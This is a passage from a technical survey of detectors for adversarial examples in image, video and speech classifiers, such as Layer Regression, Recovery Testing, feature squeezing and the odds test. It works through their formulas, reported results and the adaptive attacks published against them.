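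The values 0.867 and 0.972 also appear among the main results for DeiT, so Mumcu and Yilmaz chose these layers using the same attacks on which they report the detector's performance. The predictor trains only on clean images, but adversarial images influenced its design. Layer Regression is therefore not strictly a clean-data detector.

### Layer Regression on images, video and speech

The main tests used seven iterative attacks, including BIM and PGD, on three convolutional networks and three transformers. The average AUC over all combinations was 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100. The lowest value was 0.846, for ANDA against a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. ANDA is designed to avoid fitting its changes too closely to one network, and it was the hardest attack to detect overall.

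All seven attacks raise the classifier's loss as far as the budget allows, as the argument for the method assumes. An attack that stops just after the label changes may move the deep activations much less. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which caused the most trouble for the layer-wise autoencoders, are therefore also a harder test of this argument. The clean test set included only images that the classifier labelled correctly, so the false positive rate could be higher on clean images that it gets wrong.

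Most of the detectors in the comparison were weak. Several were methods for removing adversarial changes from an image, such as JPEG compression, which Mumcu and Yilmaz adapted to raise an alarm whenever the method changed the classifier's answer. The best of these lightweight methods had an average AUC of about 0.65. EPS-AD, which uses a large image-generating model to examine an image, did better. It matched Layer Regression's average AUC of 0.99 in a smaller test with 1,000 images and three target classifiers.

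Layer Regression's clearest advantage over EPS-AD is speed. On the same computer, it took 0.0004 seconds per image and EPS-AD took 2.9998, so it was about 7,500 times as fast. (Mumcu and Yilmaz write that it was 1.3 million times as fast, which does not fit their timings.) Layer Regression is this fast because the target classifier has already computed the activations, and the detector only runs one small network on them.

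For video, they tested the detector on two classifiers that recognise actions in short clips, MViT and X3D. They attacked each classifier with a version of PGD for video and with Flick, which makes the clip flicker. The detector's AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the four combinations. VLAD, their earlier detector, which compares the classifier with a second model, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 and did slightly better on one combination.

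For speech, they attacked the recognition model Wav2vec with FGSM, and the detector had an AUC of 0.99, though FGSM is a mild test. In one example, the model got 40% of the words wrong in an altered recording and 50% wrong in a clean one, yet the detector's error was 1.6 for the altered recording and 0.13 for the clean one. The detector was evidently not just reacting to poor transcription.

Mumcu and Yilmaz also attacked the detector and a vision transformer together by subtracting the detector's error from the classifier's loss. To make this attack harder, they randomized the order in which the slices are joined. The AUC fell to between 0.78 and 0.81. It hardly changed as the budget rose from 4/255 to 128/255, although an attacker who can move every pixel by half its range should do far better than one limited to 4/255. The attack probably failed to use the larger budget, so we can't infer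 much from these AUCs about what a better attack could achieve.

### A few large shifts

Yun and colleagues, whose comparison of LID, the LNG and Deep k-Nearest Neighbours appeared alongside their own detector, look at how a change grows from layer to layer. Let z_k be the activations of layer k and D_k the number of them. For a clean image x and an altered version x′, they define the change at layer k and its growth at the next layer as

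d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k, A_k = d₍ₖ₊₁₎ / d_k.

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the changes at five successive layers are 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.300 and 0.330, the growth factors are about 1.1, 1.1, 25 and 1.1, so almost all the growth happens between the third and fourth layers.

Yun and colleagues assume that an attack typically produces at least one growth factor larger than harmless changes produce at the same step, and that a few steps account for most of the total. To test this, they compared harmless changes (cropping, flipping and random noise) with four attacks on 12 combinations of dataset and network. At least one growth factor was unusually large for 3.57% of the harmlessly changed images and 87.51% of the attacked images, so about one attacked image in eight had no unusual growth at any step. For attacked images,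 the largest factor made up 70% of the total on average.

A detector cannot compute these factors because it receives only x′, not the clean original. Recovery Testing, the first part of Yun and colleagues' detector, tries to detect the same behaviour from one input.

### Recovery Testing

Recovery Testing works backwards, from the last layer L before the output to earlier ones. For each layer k from a chosen starting layer up to L − 1, a small network R_k learns to rebuild z_k from z_L on clean images. Its squared error on a new input is

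e_k(x) = ‖z_k(x) − R_k(z_L(x))‖².

Predicting earlier layers from later ones avoids a problem with predicting forwards, where a perfect copy of the network would never make an error, even on an adversarial example. Deep layers discard information, so many different early activations can lead to nearly the same final ones. The recovery network can't determine the early activations exactly, so it learns to produce ones typical of clean images. If an attack gives a truck the final activations of a ship, the recovery network should rebuild earlier activations that look like a ship's, while the real ones may still look like a truck's.

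Yun and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. If R_k's error on the clean image, before squaring, is at most ε, the error at layer k rises whenever

‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖ > 2ε + ‖R_k(z_L(x′)) − R_k(z_L(x))‖.

This reverses the condition for Layer Regression. The change at layer k has to exceed the change in the recovery network's guess by at least twice the clean error. If an attack changes the early activations in the way one would expect from the final activations, the error may not rise.

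The detector then combines the errors of the K recovered layers into one score:

RT(x) = [ ln K − H(p) ] · ln( (e₁ + … + e_K) / K ).

Here p is the softmax of the errors, so the share of layer i is pᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), and the shares add up to 1. Their entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is ln K when all the shares are equal and falls towards zero as one share approaches 1. The first factor therefore measures how concentrated the errors are in a few layers, and the second measures their average size.

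With four layers, ln K is 1.386. For errors of (1, 1, 1, 5), the softmax gives three shares of 0.017 and one of 0.948, so the entropy is 0.262 and the first factor is 1.386 − 0.262 = 1.124. The average error is 2, so the second factor is ln 2 = 0.693 and the score is 1.124 × 0.693 = 0.78. The table compares this with two cases where the errors are even.

| Errors in the four layers | Concentration factor | Log of the average error | RT score |
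|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

An input with errors ten times the normal size in every layer gets the same score as an ordinary one. The factors are multiplied, so when the errors are equal across layers, the first factor is zero and the second has no effect. Raising the errors can even lower the score, which falls from 0.78 to 0 when the errors go from (1, 1, 1, 5) to (5, 5, 5, 5). The proof that the error rises at one layer therefore does not show that the score rises.

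Recovery Testing cannot detect shifts spread evenly across layers because its formula assumes a few large shifts. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is empirical and depends on the setting, and is not a universal property of adversarial examples. The formula also assumes that errors behave like the changes they stand for, which they may not. For example, a sudden change near the end of the network might make the guesses for all earlier layers wrong by similar amounts. In Yun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean images had fairly even errors and several attacks produced one or a few peaks, but this finding covers only those attacks.

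The concentration factor may not improve detection enough to justify the blind spot it creates. When Yun and colleagues removed it, the average AUC over five attacks fell by only 1.04 points, to 95.38%. Removing the average error instead lowered the AUC by about ten points. A score that used only the log of the average error would give the even shift 2.30 and the single peak 0.69, so it would flag the even shift first.

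### Testing the output and joining the scores

Recovery Testing rebuilds an earlier layer from a later one, so it cannot check the output layer. Logit-layer Testing checks this layer, which gives the labels scores, called logits, that the network then turns into probabilities. It uses up to about six image transformations, which initially leave the image unchanged. Training on clean images then adjusts them, favouring transformations that change the activations inside the network but barely affect the predicted probabilities.

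For a new image x and transformation W, the detector measures two things. Δz is the average squared change in the activations of selected layers when W is applied. Δℓ is the squared distance between the probabilities after the transformation and a vector with 1 for the originally predicted label and 0 for the others. With G transformations, the score is

LT(x) = (1/G) Σ [ ln( H · Δℓ ) − ln( Δz ) ],

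where H is the entropy of the original probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. Again, the actual formula adds small constants to keep the logarithms finite. The score is high if the answer changes a lot compared with the activations inside the network, especially when the classifier was unsure to begin with.

Suppose there are two labels and one transformation, with Δz = 2. The transformation changes a clean image's probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2). H is 0.325 and Δℓ is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so the score is ln(0.325 × 0.08 / 2) = −4.3. An attacked image close to the boundary goes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7). H is 0.673 and Δℓ is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, so the score is −1.1. Whenever a transformation changes the label, Δℓ is at least 0.5.

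The score depends heavily on combining its parts. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the entropy lowered the AUC for PGD from 98.61% to 59.37%, and leaving out Δz lowered it to 65.49%.

To join the two scores, Yun and colleagues first put them on the same scale. They find where each score ranks among the scores of clean images and convert the rank to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. A score higher than 97.5% of clean scores becomes 1.96, and a median score becomes 0. The fused score, RLT, is

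RLT(x) = RT_norm(x)² + LT_norm(x)².

An input with an RT score at the 97.5th percentile and a median LT score gets a combined score of 3.84. An input with both scores at the 97.5th percentile gets 7.68. The combined score is a squared Mahalanobis distance in two dimensions, without a term for correlation between the RT and LT scores.

Squaring makes RLT respond to unusually low scores as well as high ones. RLT could therefore flag the even shift, whose RT score is zero, if zero is unusually low for a clean image. If clean images often have RT scores near zero, RLT could detect the shift only through an unusual LT score.

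Yun and colleagues set the threshold using clean images held out from training and ranking. For n such images and a target false positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If future clean images come from the same source, this keeps the false positive rate at or below α on average over possible calibration sets. The rule needs at least 19 images for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate. With 5,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the false positive rate on another 5,000 images was 5.58%. When the kind of clean image changed, the detector sometimes flagged too many, and recalibrating on new images brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%.

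### Results against attackers unaware of the detector

The table shows AUCs in per cent for the two separate scores. The classifiers are a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. These and the budgets are the same as in the comparison of older detectors.

| Dataset | Attack | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 99.93 | 97.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 96.89 | 98.61 |
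| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 99.99 | 97.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 99.99 | 99.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 85.38 | 97.47 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 94.31 | 96.18 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 99.99 | 97.89 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 92.18 | 94.06 |

These figures are high for a detector that never trains on adversarial examples. For PGD on CIFAR-10, both scores are more than 30 points higher than those of LID and the LNG when those detectors had not trained on PGD.

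Recovery Testing is weakest against the Square attack, and Yun and colleagues do not explain why. The attack's changes may spread more evenly over the layers, or show up mostly in layers before the first one the detector recovers. Logit-layer Testing does much better on Square.

Fusing the two scores does not always improve detection. For FGSM on ImageNet, RLT reached 97.60%, higher than either score alone. For Square on CIFAR-10, it reached 95.95%, lower than Logit-layer Testing alone, and for Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, it reached 91.19%, lower than either score alone. RLT gives both scores the same weight for every input, so a score that carries little information about an attack adds noise to the other. Choosing the better score would require knowing the attack, and that information is not available to a detector built only from clean data.

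BEYOND, a detector that relies on a large second network, did better than RLT in both of these weak cases, scoring 99.27% on Square and 95.46% on Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Yun and colleagues also tested RLT against SimBA, which queries the classifier for its output instead of using gradients. With 1,000 queries per image and a budget of 8/255, SimBA reduced the robust accuracy of the undefended ResNet-110 to 5.54%. With RLT at a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy was 97.62%. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that attackers succeed much more often when they include RLT's score in their objective.

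### What the detector costs

Yun and colleagues compared the computation and parameters that four detectors need to protect the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. FLOPs are arithmetic operations, given here in billions. The last column gives each detector's parameter count as a multiple of the classifier's. Like BEYOND, Mao's 2021 method relies on a separately trained network.

| Detector | FLOPs (billions) | Parameters (millions) | Size relative to the classifier |
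|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 5.25 | 38.12 | 22.02 |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 11.91 |
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.33 | 4.81 |
| RLT | 0.491 | 2.59 | 1.49 |

RLT has by far the fewest parameters, but the LNG needs about 40% less computation. Even RLT has one and a half times as many parameters as ResNet-110, the classifier it protects. ResNet-110 is small, though, with fewer than two million parameters, so a large second network such as BEYOND's would add proportionally less to a bigger classifier.

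## Checking whether a prediction survives small changes or a second opinion

Logit-layer Testing, one half of the detector by Yun and colleagues, belongs to an older line of work that examines a classifier's predictions rather than its activations. These detectors slightly alter the input or the classifier, or compare its prediction with another model's, and flag the input if the prediction changes too much. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, they assume that a classifier's predictions on natural examples stay stable under these changes. Feinman's dropout detector alters the classifier by switching off random units. Altering the input is more common because it works with any network.

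### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Their detector removes some of this detail with simple operations called squeezers, runs the classifier again, and compares the outputs.

One squeezer reduces the colour depth. To store a pixel value between 0 and 1 in i bits, it multiplies the value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. At 3 bits, 0.60 becomes 0.571. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.63, it still becomes 0.571, so the change disappears. But if an attacker raises a pixel from 0.63 to 0.66, its rounded value goes from 0.571 to 0.714, almost five times the original change. Rounding therefore erases many small changes and magnifies a few. Rounding works best on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With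 a single bit and a cutoff of 0.5, a change of 0.3 to such a pixel has no effect.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes the isolated altered pixels that L0 attacks leave behind. Another squeezer, non-local means, averages similar patches from different parts of the picture.

Let P(x) be the classifier's label probabilities for an image x, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be its squeezed versions. The score is

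s(x) = maxᵢ ‖P(x) − P(xᵢ)‖₁,

where the L1 norm adds up the absolute differences over all labels. If squeezing changes the probabilities of "airplane" and "ship" from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8), the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The highest possible score is 2.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of a set of clean images exceeded it. They tested the detector on eleven attacks by attackers unaware of it, and counted only adversarial images that fooled the classifier.

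| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Attacks caught | FPR on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using only clean images, but they chose each combination of squeezers by how well it detected the eleven attacks. Feature squeezing, like Layer Regression, is therefore not strictly a clean-data detector.

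The averages also don't show that the detector missed many FGSM and BIM images on CIFAR-10. It caught only 21% and 55% of them, respectively, but at least 98% of the images from every version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger changes, which squeezers are less able to undo. Their measurements don't support this for BIM, so the cause remains unclear. The L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack changed CIFAR-10 images more than BIM did, in both the L∞ and the L2 norm.

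### Fooling the classifier on both versions

Warren He and colleagues attacked feature squeezing within months, in the same 2017 study that combined Gong's, Metzen's and Feinman's detectors. An adversarial image passes the detector if the classifier gives it the same wrong answer before and after squeezing. They therefore ran Carlini and Wagner's attack using gradients from both the unsmoothed and smoothed versions of the image. The colour squeezer rounds pixel values, which gives no useful gradient, so they left it out of the optimisation. They checked every intermediate image against the full detector, restarted the search from several random points, and kept only images that scored below the detector's threshold of 0.3076.

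The attack succeeded on every image tested. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average L2 change of 0.601, compared with 0.214 for an undefended classifier, but the changes remained imperceptible. The adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so by the detector's measure they were more stable than the originals.

Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their own MNIST classifier with their much lower threshold of 0.0029. An untargeted attack now succeeded on 68% of images, and attacks aimed at the least likely label on 24%. They also objected that the altered digits were often unrecognisable. When they clipped every pixel's change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But this is not a fair test of a 0.3 limit, because they clipped the images after the attack had finished, and an attacker with that limit would search within it from the start.

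Choosing the black-and-white cutoff at random reduced the untargeted success rate from 68% to 17%. An attack on three cutoffs at once raised the rate to 46.5%, but needed still larger changes to the images. Dropout's randomness had likewise made attacks harder without preventing them. All of these tests used MNIST, on which squeezing works best.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) got past the joint detector with little visible distortion by running existing attacks at stronger settings, without a special objective. LID had failed in the same way. Squeezing can push an image back across a boundary that it has only just crossed, but a more confident attack probably moves the image too far for that.

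### Which way the scores move under noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses random noise instead of squeezers, and examines both the direction and the size of the change in the classifier's scores.

Suppose the classifier gives an image x the label y. For any other label z, the log-odds are the gap between the two scores, Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y, which is negative because y has the highest score. The odds test adds noise η to many copies of the image and computes the average change in this gap:

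D_z(x) = average over η of [ (Z(x+η)_z − Z(x+η)_y) − (Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y) ].

It then subtracts the mean of this change on clean images and divides by its standard deviation, using a separate mean and standard deviation for each pair of labels. If the result exceeds a threshold for any z, the test flags the image and suggests z as the correct label.

For example, the classifier might score an image at 10 for "airplane" and 8 for "ship", so the ship score minus the airplane score is −2. With noise, the average scores are 8.5 and 9, so this gap rises by 2.5 to +0.5. If noise raises the gap for clean airplanes by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the change for this image is (2.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 4.2 standard deviations above average. With a threshold of 3, the test flags the image as a ship altered to look like an airplane.

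The idea is that an attack finds a change that fits one image so precisely that noise spoils the fit. An adversarial image also stays close to its original. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Roth and colleagues, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the data. Noise should therefore push the scores back towards the original label rather than in an arbitrary direction. Roth and colleagues describe adversarial images as lying in a cone-shaped region surrounded by inputs that get the correct label.

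Against PGD, the test detected 93.8% to 99.1% of adversarial images on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and at least 99.6% on five ImageNet classifiers. It flagged no more than 1.9% of clean images on any classifier. Roth and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at every step, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. This attack lowered the detection rate on CIFAR-10 to between 71% and 81%.

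### Copying the scores of clean images

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) argues that that adaptive attack has the wrong goal. It makes the incorrect label robust to noise, but the detector checks whether the scores change under noise as they do on clean images. So the paper's own attack directly aims to make the scores change that way.

For each label t, the attacker averages the scores of clean images that the classifier labels t. Call this list of averages h_t, and let h′_t be the corresponding list for noisy copies of those images. The attack then minimises

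0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖₂ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′+η) − h′_t‖₂

within the perturbation budget. An image that reaches both targets has the scores of a typical clean image labelled t, with and without noise. No term mentions the detector's threshold or its formula.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They also built a stronger detector by training a small neural network on adversarial examples, with the clean and noisy scores together as input. The table shows detection rates at an FPR of 5%, using the noise level at which the odds test did best against the ordinary attack.

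| Attack | Odds test | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's objective | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Copying clean scores | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Both detectors flagged clean images more often than adversarial images made to match clean images' scores. This happened because the attack aims at the average clean image, and few real images are that close to the average.

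A designer might respond by flagging images that are too typical. Hosseini and colleagues tried a version of this by training the neural-network detector on the copied-score images, after which it detected 62.7% of them. An attack that added the new detector to its objective reduced this to 1.7%. They then trained the detector repeatedly against fresh adaptive attacks, but it still detected only 2.9% of images from a final adaptive attack. They conclude that nobody can detect adversarial examples from the statistics of a classifier's scores. The experiments cover one classifier and detectors of one design, so they support a weaker claim, that ordinary attacks produce the drift towards the correct label but adversarial images in general need not show it.

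*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a similar diagnosis from earlier work, which said the odds test was based on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues also broke the odds test, along with twelve other defences.

### Two criteria that pull in opposite directions

An image that resists noise must lie some way inside the region of its label. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to use this fact to detect adversarial images. Clean images resist random noise, yet a gradient-based attack can change their labels in a few steps. They reasoned that an adversarial image that resists noise will usually lie too deep inside the wrong label's region for its label to change that quickly.

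Their detector therefore applies two criteria:

- Noise criterion: add Gaussian noise to the image and measure the L1 change in the label probabilities, Δ = ‖P(x) − P(x+η)‖₁. Flag the image if Δ is large.
- Attack criterion: attack the image and count the gradient steps K needed to change its label, both to a chosen label and to any other label. Flag the image if either count is large.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101. When the attacker ignored the detector, the noise criterion separated adversarial from clean images. When the attacker also minimised Δ, the adversarial images began to pass the noise criterion after about 100 optimisation steps. At about the same point, K, the number of gradient steps needed to change an image's label, began to exceed that of clean images. After 400 optimisation steps, the middle ranges of K for clean and adversarial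 images hardly overlapped.

They then attacked both criteria together. An attacker can't follow the gradient of K because it is a whole number, so they replaced it with a term that rewards images whose label would change after a single gradient step. In the worst case for the L∞ attacks they tried, the detector caught 49% of adversarial images while wrongly rejecting 20% of clean ones. They say earlier detectors caught none in this case, but the result is modest even at face value.

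Tramèr and colleagues also broke this detector. Its two criteria conflict less than they seem to, since clean images satisfy both. An attacker only has to find a misclassified image that also satisfies both, and whether one exists depends on how far noise and gradient steps move an image.

Suppose the boundary near an adversarial image is flat. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about σ, however many pixels there are, because most of the noise points in other directions. A gradient-sign step of size α changes every pixel value by α in whichever direction brings the image closer to the boundary. If the boundary depends about equally on all n pixel values, the step moves the image α√n towards it. With n = 150,000, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, noise typically moves the image 0.1 towards or away from the boundary, while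 one step moves it 3.9 closer. An image at distance 0.5 is five standard deviations of noise from the boundary, but one step can cross it. At any distance between about 0.3 and 3.9, noise rarely changes the prediction but one step does, so the image satisfies both criteria.

Real boundaries curve, so the actual range may be narrower. But the calculation explains how clean images can satisfy both criteria, and an attacker can use the same geometry. In the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, the objective rewarded robustness to noise and set no limit on depth, so the attack moved the images too deep. K rose as Δ fell because of this objective. The combined objective had to balance several terms, and such objectives are hard to optimise, as Carlini and Wagner's failed attack on dropout showed. The 49% therefore probably reflected how hard that objective was to optimise more than the strength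 of the detector.

### Asking another model

Every detector so far in this section gets its predictions from the classifier under attack. BEYOND, from *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), adds a self-supervised model, a network that learns from unlabelled images to give similar representations to differently altered versions of the same picture. The detector makes many altered versions of the input, such as by cropping or recolouring it, and passes them to this model. It counts how many the model labels the same way the classifier labelled the input, and measures how similar their representations are to the input's. It flags the input if too few labels match or the representations differ too much.

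Both models should still label a clean picture of a truck as a truck after it is cropped. If an attack has made the classifier call the truck a ship, the self-supervised model will probably still label most of the cropped copies as trucks. The representations provide a separate check, since the attacked image's representation in the second model may be unstable even if that model gives the image the wrong label. The second network accounts for BEYOND's size in Yun's comparison of computing requirements, and probably for its better result on the Square attack.

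Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, drop the altered copies and compare two models on the unaltered input. If the protected classifier gives x the label y, and g_y(x) is the probability that an auxiliary model gives to that label, the score of their Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) is

1 − g_y(x).

If the classifier predicts "airplane" and the auxiliary model gives that label a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. If the auxiliary model gives it 0.05, the score is 0.95. The score can be high even when the auxiliary model is wrong about the image, as long as it gives the classifier's label a low probability.

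The choice of auxiliary model matters because adversarial examples tend to transfer between similar networks. Han and colleagues attacked VGG19, a convolutional network, using PGD with a budget of 8/255, and showed images that it wrongly called "airplane" to four auxiliary models. A normally trained ResNet-34, also a convolutional network, still gave "airplane" high probabilities. A vision transformer, CLIP and an adversarially trained ResNet-34 (one taught to classify adversarial examples correctly) gave it low probabilities. So a different architecture or a different way of training was enough to make the auxiliary model disagree with VGG19.

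PID needs only the predicted label from the classifier it protects. Its average AUC over seven attacks was 99.29% on CIFAR-10 and 98.31% on ImageNet, or 99.30% and 96.81% when the classifier was adversarially trained. The attacks included Square, AutoAttack and VNI-FGSM, which aims to produce examples that transfer between models. Han and colleagues stress the results on adversarially trained classifiers because many detectors are much less accurate on them.

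When a detector compares a classifier with an auxiliary model, a high AUC against attacks on the classifier alone mainly shows that the auxiliary model was not under attack. An attacker who knows about the auxiliary model can try to fool both. Warren He and colleagues did this in 2017 to an earlier kind of second opinion, an ensemble by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné. For ten labels, the ensemble has one classifier trained on all the labels and 20 trained on subsets of them, and it treats disagreement among them as a warning. The attack added a loss term for every classifier trained on the target label. For every MNIST image, it found an adversarial version on which all these classifiers agreed, and the average change was 81% larger than for a single network. An attacker could use the same method against a convolutional network and a transformer, though fooling both may be harder than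 fooling 21 related networks.

### Clean images near a boundary

The premise behind all these detectors is weakest for clean images that are ambiguous to the classifier. A distant ship photographed against a bright sky might get a probability of 0.55 for "ship" and 0.45 for "airplane", and a little blur could reverse the order. The prediction for this clean image is as unstable as that for many adversarial images. Logit-layer Testing, for example, cannot distinguish it from an attacked image whose probabilities and activations change by the same amounts.

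The thresholds for feature squeezing show how often small changes also shift predictions on clean images. On MNIST, squeezing barely affected clean digits, and 95% of them scored below 0.0029. On CIFAR-10, the threshold had to be 1.14 to keep false alarms near 5%. An L1 distance of 1.14 means that squeezing moved 57% of the total probability from some labels to others. The detector therefore also accepts adversarial images with large shifts. For example, an adversarial image whose probabilities go from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.75) scores 1.0 and passes, although squeezing changed its label.

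Squeezing also makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing with a 2 × 2 window raised accuracy on adversarial images from 2% to 77%, but lowered it on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%. Smoothing therefore changed the predicted label of at least one clean image in twenty.

Distance to the boundary does not help tell the two cases apart. Roth and colleagues found that clean images were slightly closer to the nearest boundary, with an average L2 distance of 0.27, compared with 0.37 for adversarial images. The odds test should tolerate some ambiguity because it measures the direction of the change and compares it with the usual change for each pair of labels. If noise often moves clean ships a little towards "airplane", the test subtracts that movement before it evaluates an image.

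The false positive rates suggest this worked. The most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier in their tests mislabelled 3.8% of clean images, and the odds test flagged only 0.2% of clean images. If both figures cover the same test set, the odds test flagged at most about one in nineteen of the mislabelled images. The test seems to have detected something more specific than instability, although Hosseini's attack later removed that signal.

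Other detectors do react to mistakes on clean images. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) describes Argos, which looks for discrepancies between an image and the label the classifier gave it. Argos therefore also flags clean images that the classifier mislabels, and the paper notes that this is common among other detection methods. These alarms count towards the FPR, but the system's user may want wrong answers to be rejected.

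PID has the same property, since a clean image that only the auxiliary model labels correctly gets a high score. Han and colleagues also considered a score that subtracts the auxiliary model's probability from the classifier's own, f_y(x) − g_y(x). For an ambiguous clean image to which both models give 0.5, this score is 0, while the simpler score is 0.5. If an attack leaves the classifier only 50% confident in the wrong label and the auxiliary model gives that label 0.1, the subtraction gives 0.4 and the simpler score gives 0.9. The subtraction therefore lowers the scores of ambiguous clean images, but it also makes low-confidence attacks harder to detect. Han and colleagues found the simpler score the most effective of the four they designed.

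## Why detectors that model normal behaviour are still evaded

Clean-data detectors don't learn the traces of particular attacks, so an attack shouldn't get past them merely because it is new. But attackers who know about these detectors do get past them. The case for clean-data detectors has three steps:

1. An input that fools the classifier produces abnormal activations.
2. The detector gives abnormal activations a high score.
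3. An attacker can't bring the score back down without exceeding the perturbation budget or losing the wrong label.

A detector could not be evaded if every attacked image had abnormal activations and a high score. But designers can test this only with the attacks they have, and such tests show at most that it is usually true. An attacker looks for exceptions, so the designer also has to show that none exist within the perturbation budget.

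### Copying another image's activations

Fooling a classifier may not require abnormal activations. The activations that lead a classifier to label an image "ship" are normal for clean pictures of ships. If a picture of a truck produced the same activations, the classifier would mislabel it even though none of the activations were unusual.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how to make such pictures. They take a source image x and a guide image x_g that shows something else, and look for the altered image x′ that minimises

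‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε,

where φ gives the activations of one chosen layer. The formula contains no label. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats the method as a variant of an early attack, with a hidden layer as its target instead of the output.

Sabour and colleagues mostly used CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and let each pixel change by at most 10/255. When they altered an image to match a guide image's activations in the last hidden layer, its distance to the guide in that layer averaged 12% of the original image's distance. In 100 random pairs, the classifier never gave the altered image its original label, and it gave the guide's label 95% of the time. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images.

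They also fitted a Gaussian to the activations of real images close to the guide and computed how probable the altered image's activations were under it. Density and Mahalanobis detectors make nearly the same check. The altered images had activations typical of the real ones. Images from an attack that aimed only to change the label did not, which may be why detectors of this type did well in tests that used such attacks.

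The attack worked about as well on the last hidden layer of networks with random weights. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the structure of deep networks, more than their training, makes it possible to copy activations.

However, the attack doesn't make every layer match. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations, those from early layers still resembled the source, while those from later layers resembled the guide. Even when they targeted an early layer, the same budget closed only about a third of the distance. This leaves a mismatch that a detector relating early layers to late ones, such as Recovery Testing, could use. So the claim about abnormal activations fails for detectors that model a single deep layer, but it may hold for those that model relationships between layers.

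The attack was also less reliable on small images. It worked on some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Most research on detectors uses CIFAR-10, so these results alone don't show that an attacker could evade a given detector on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues did not test any detectors, and left open whether someone could train a model to recognise their images.

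### Abnormal activations with ordinary scores

A detector can miss an abnormality even when nobody is trying to hide it. Yun and colleagues measured how an attack's changes grow from layer to layer, and also checked the Logit-layer Testing score of the attacked images. For 7.26% of these images, neither the score nor the largest growth factor was unusually high. The share was 0.06% for PGD, 8.88% for AutoAttack and 14.01% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A real detector would have even less information, because it can't compute the growth factors.

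Harmless changes to an image can also raise the score. With RLT's threshold set for an FPR of 5%, pixelating clean images raised the FPR to 78.78%, and adding Gaussian noise raised it to 35%. Changes in brightness and contrast had almost no effect.

A designer can fix this by including such images when setting the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks because it accepts more variation as normal. In a related test, a threshold set on cropped images caught 96% of attacks but flagged 27% of flipped images and 22% of noisy ones. Setting it on all three kinds of image brought the FPR back to about 5% on each but lowered the detection rate to 88%.

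### Two goals and one budget

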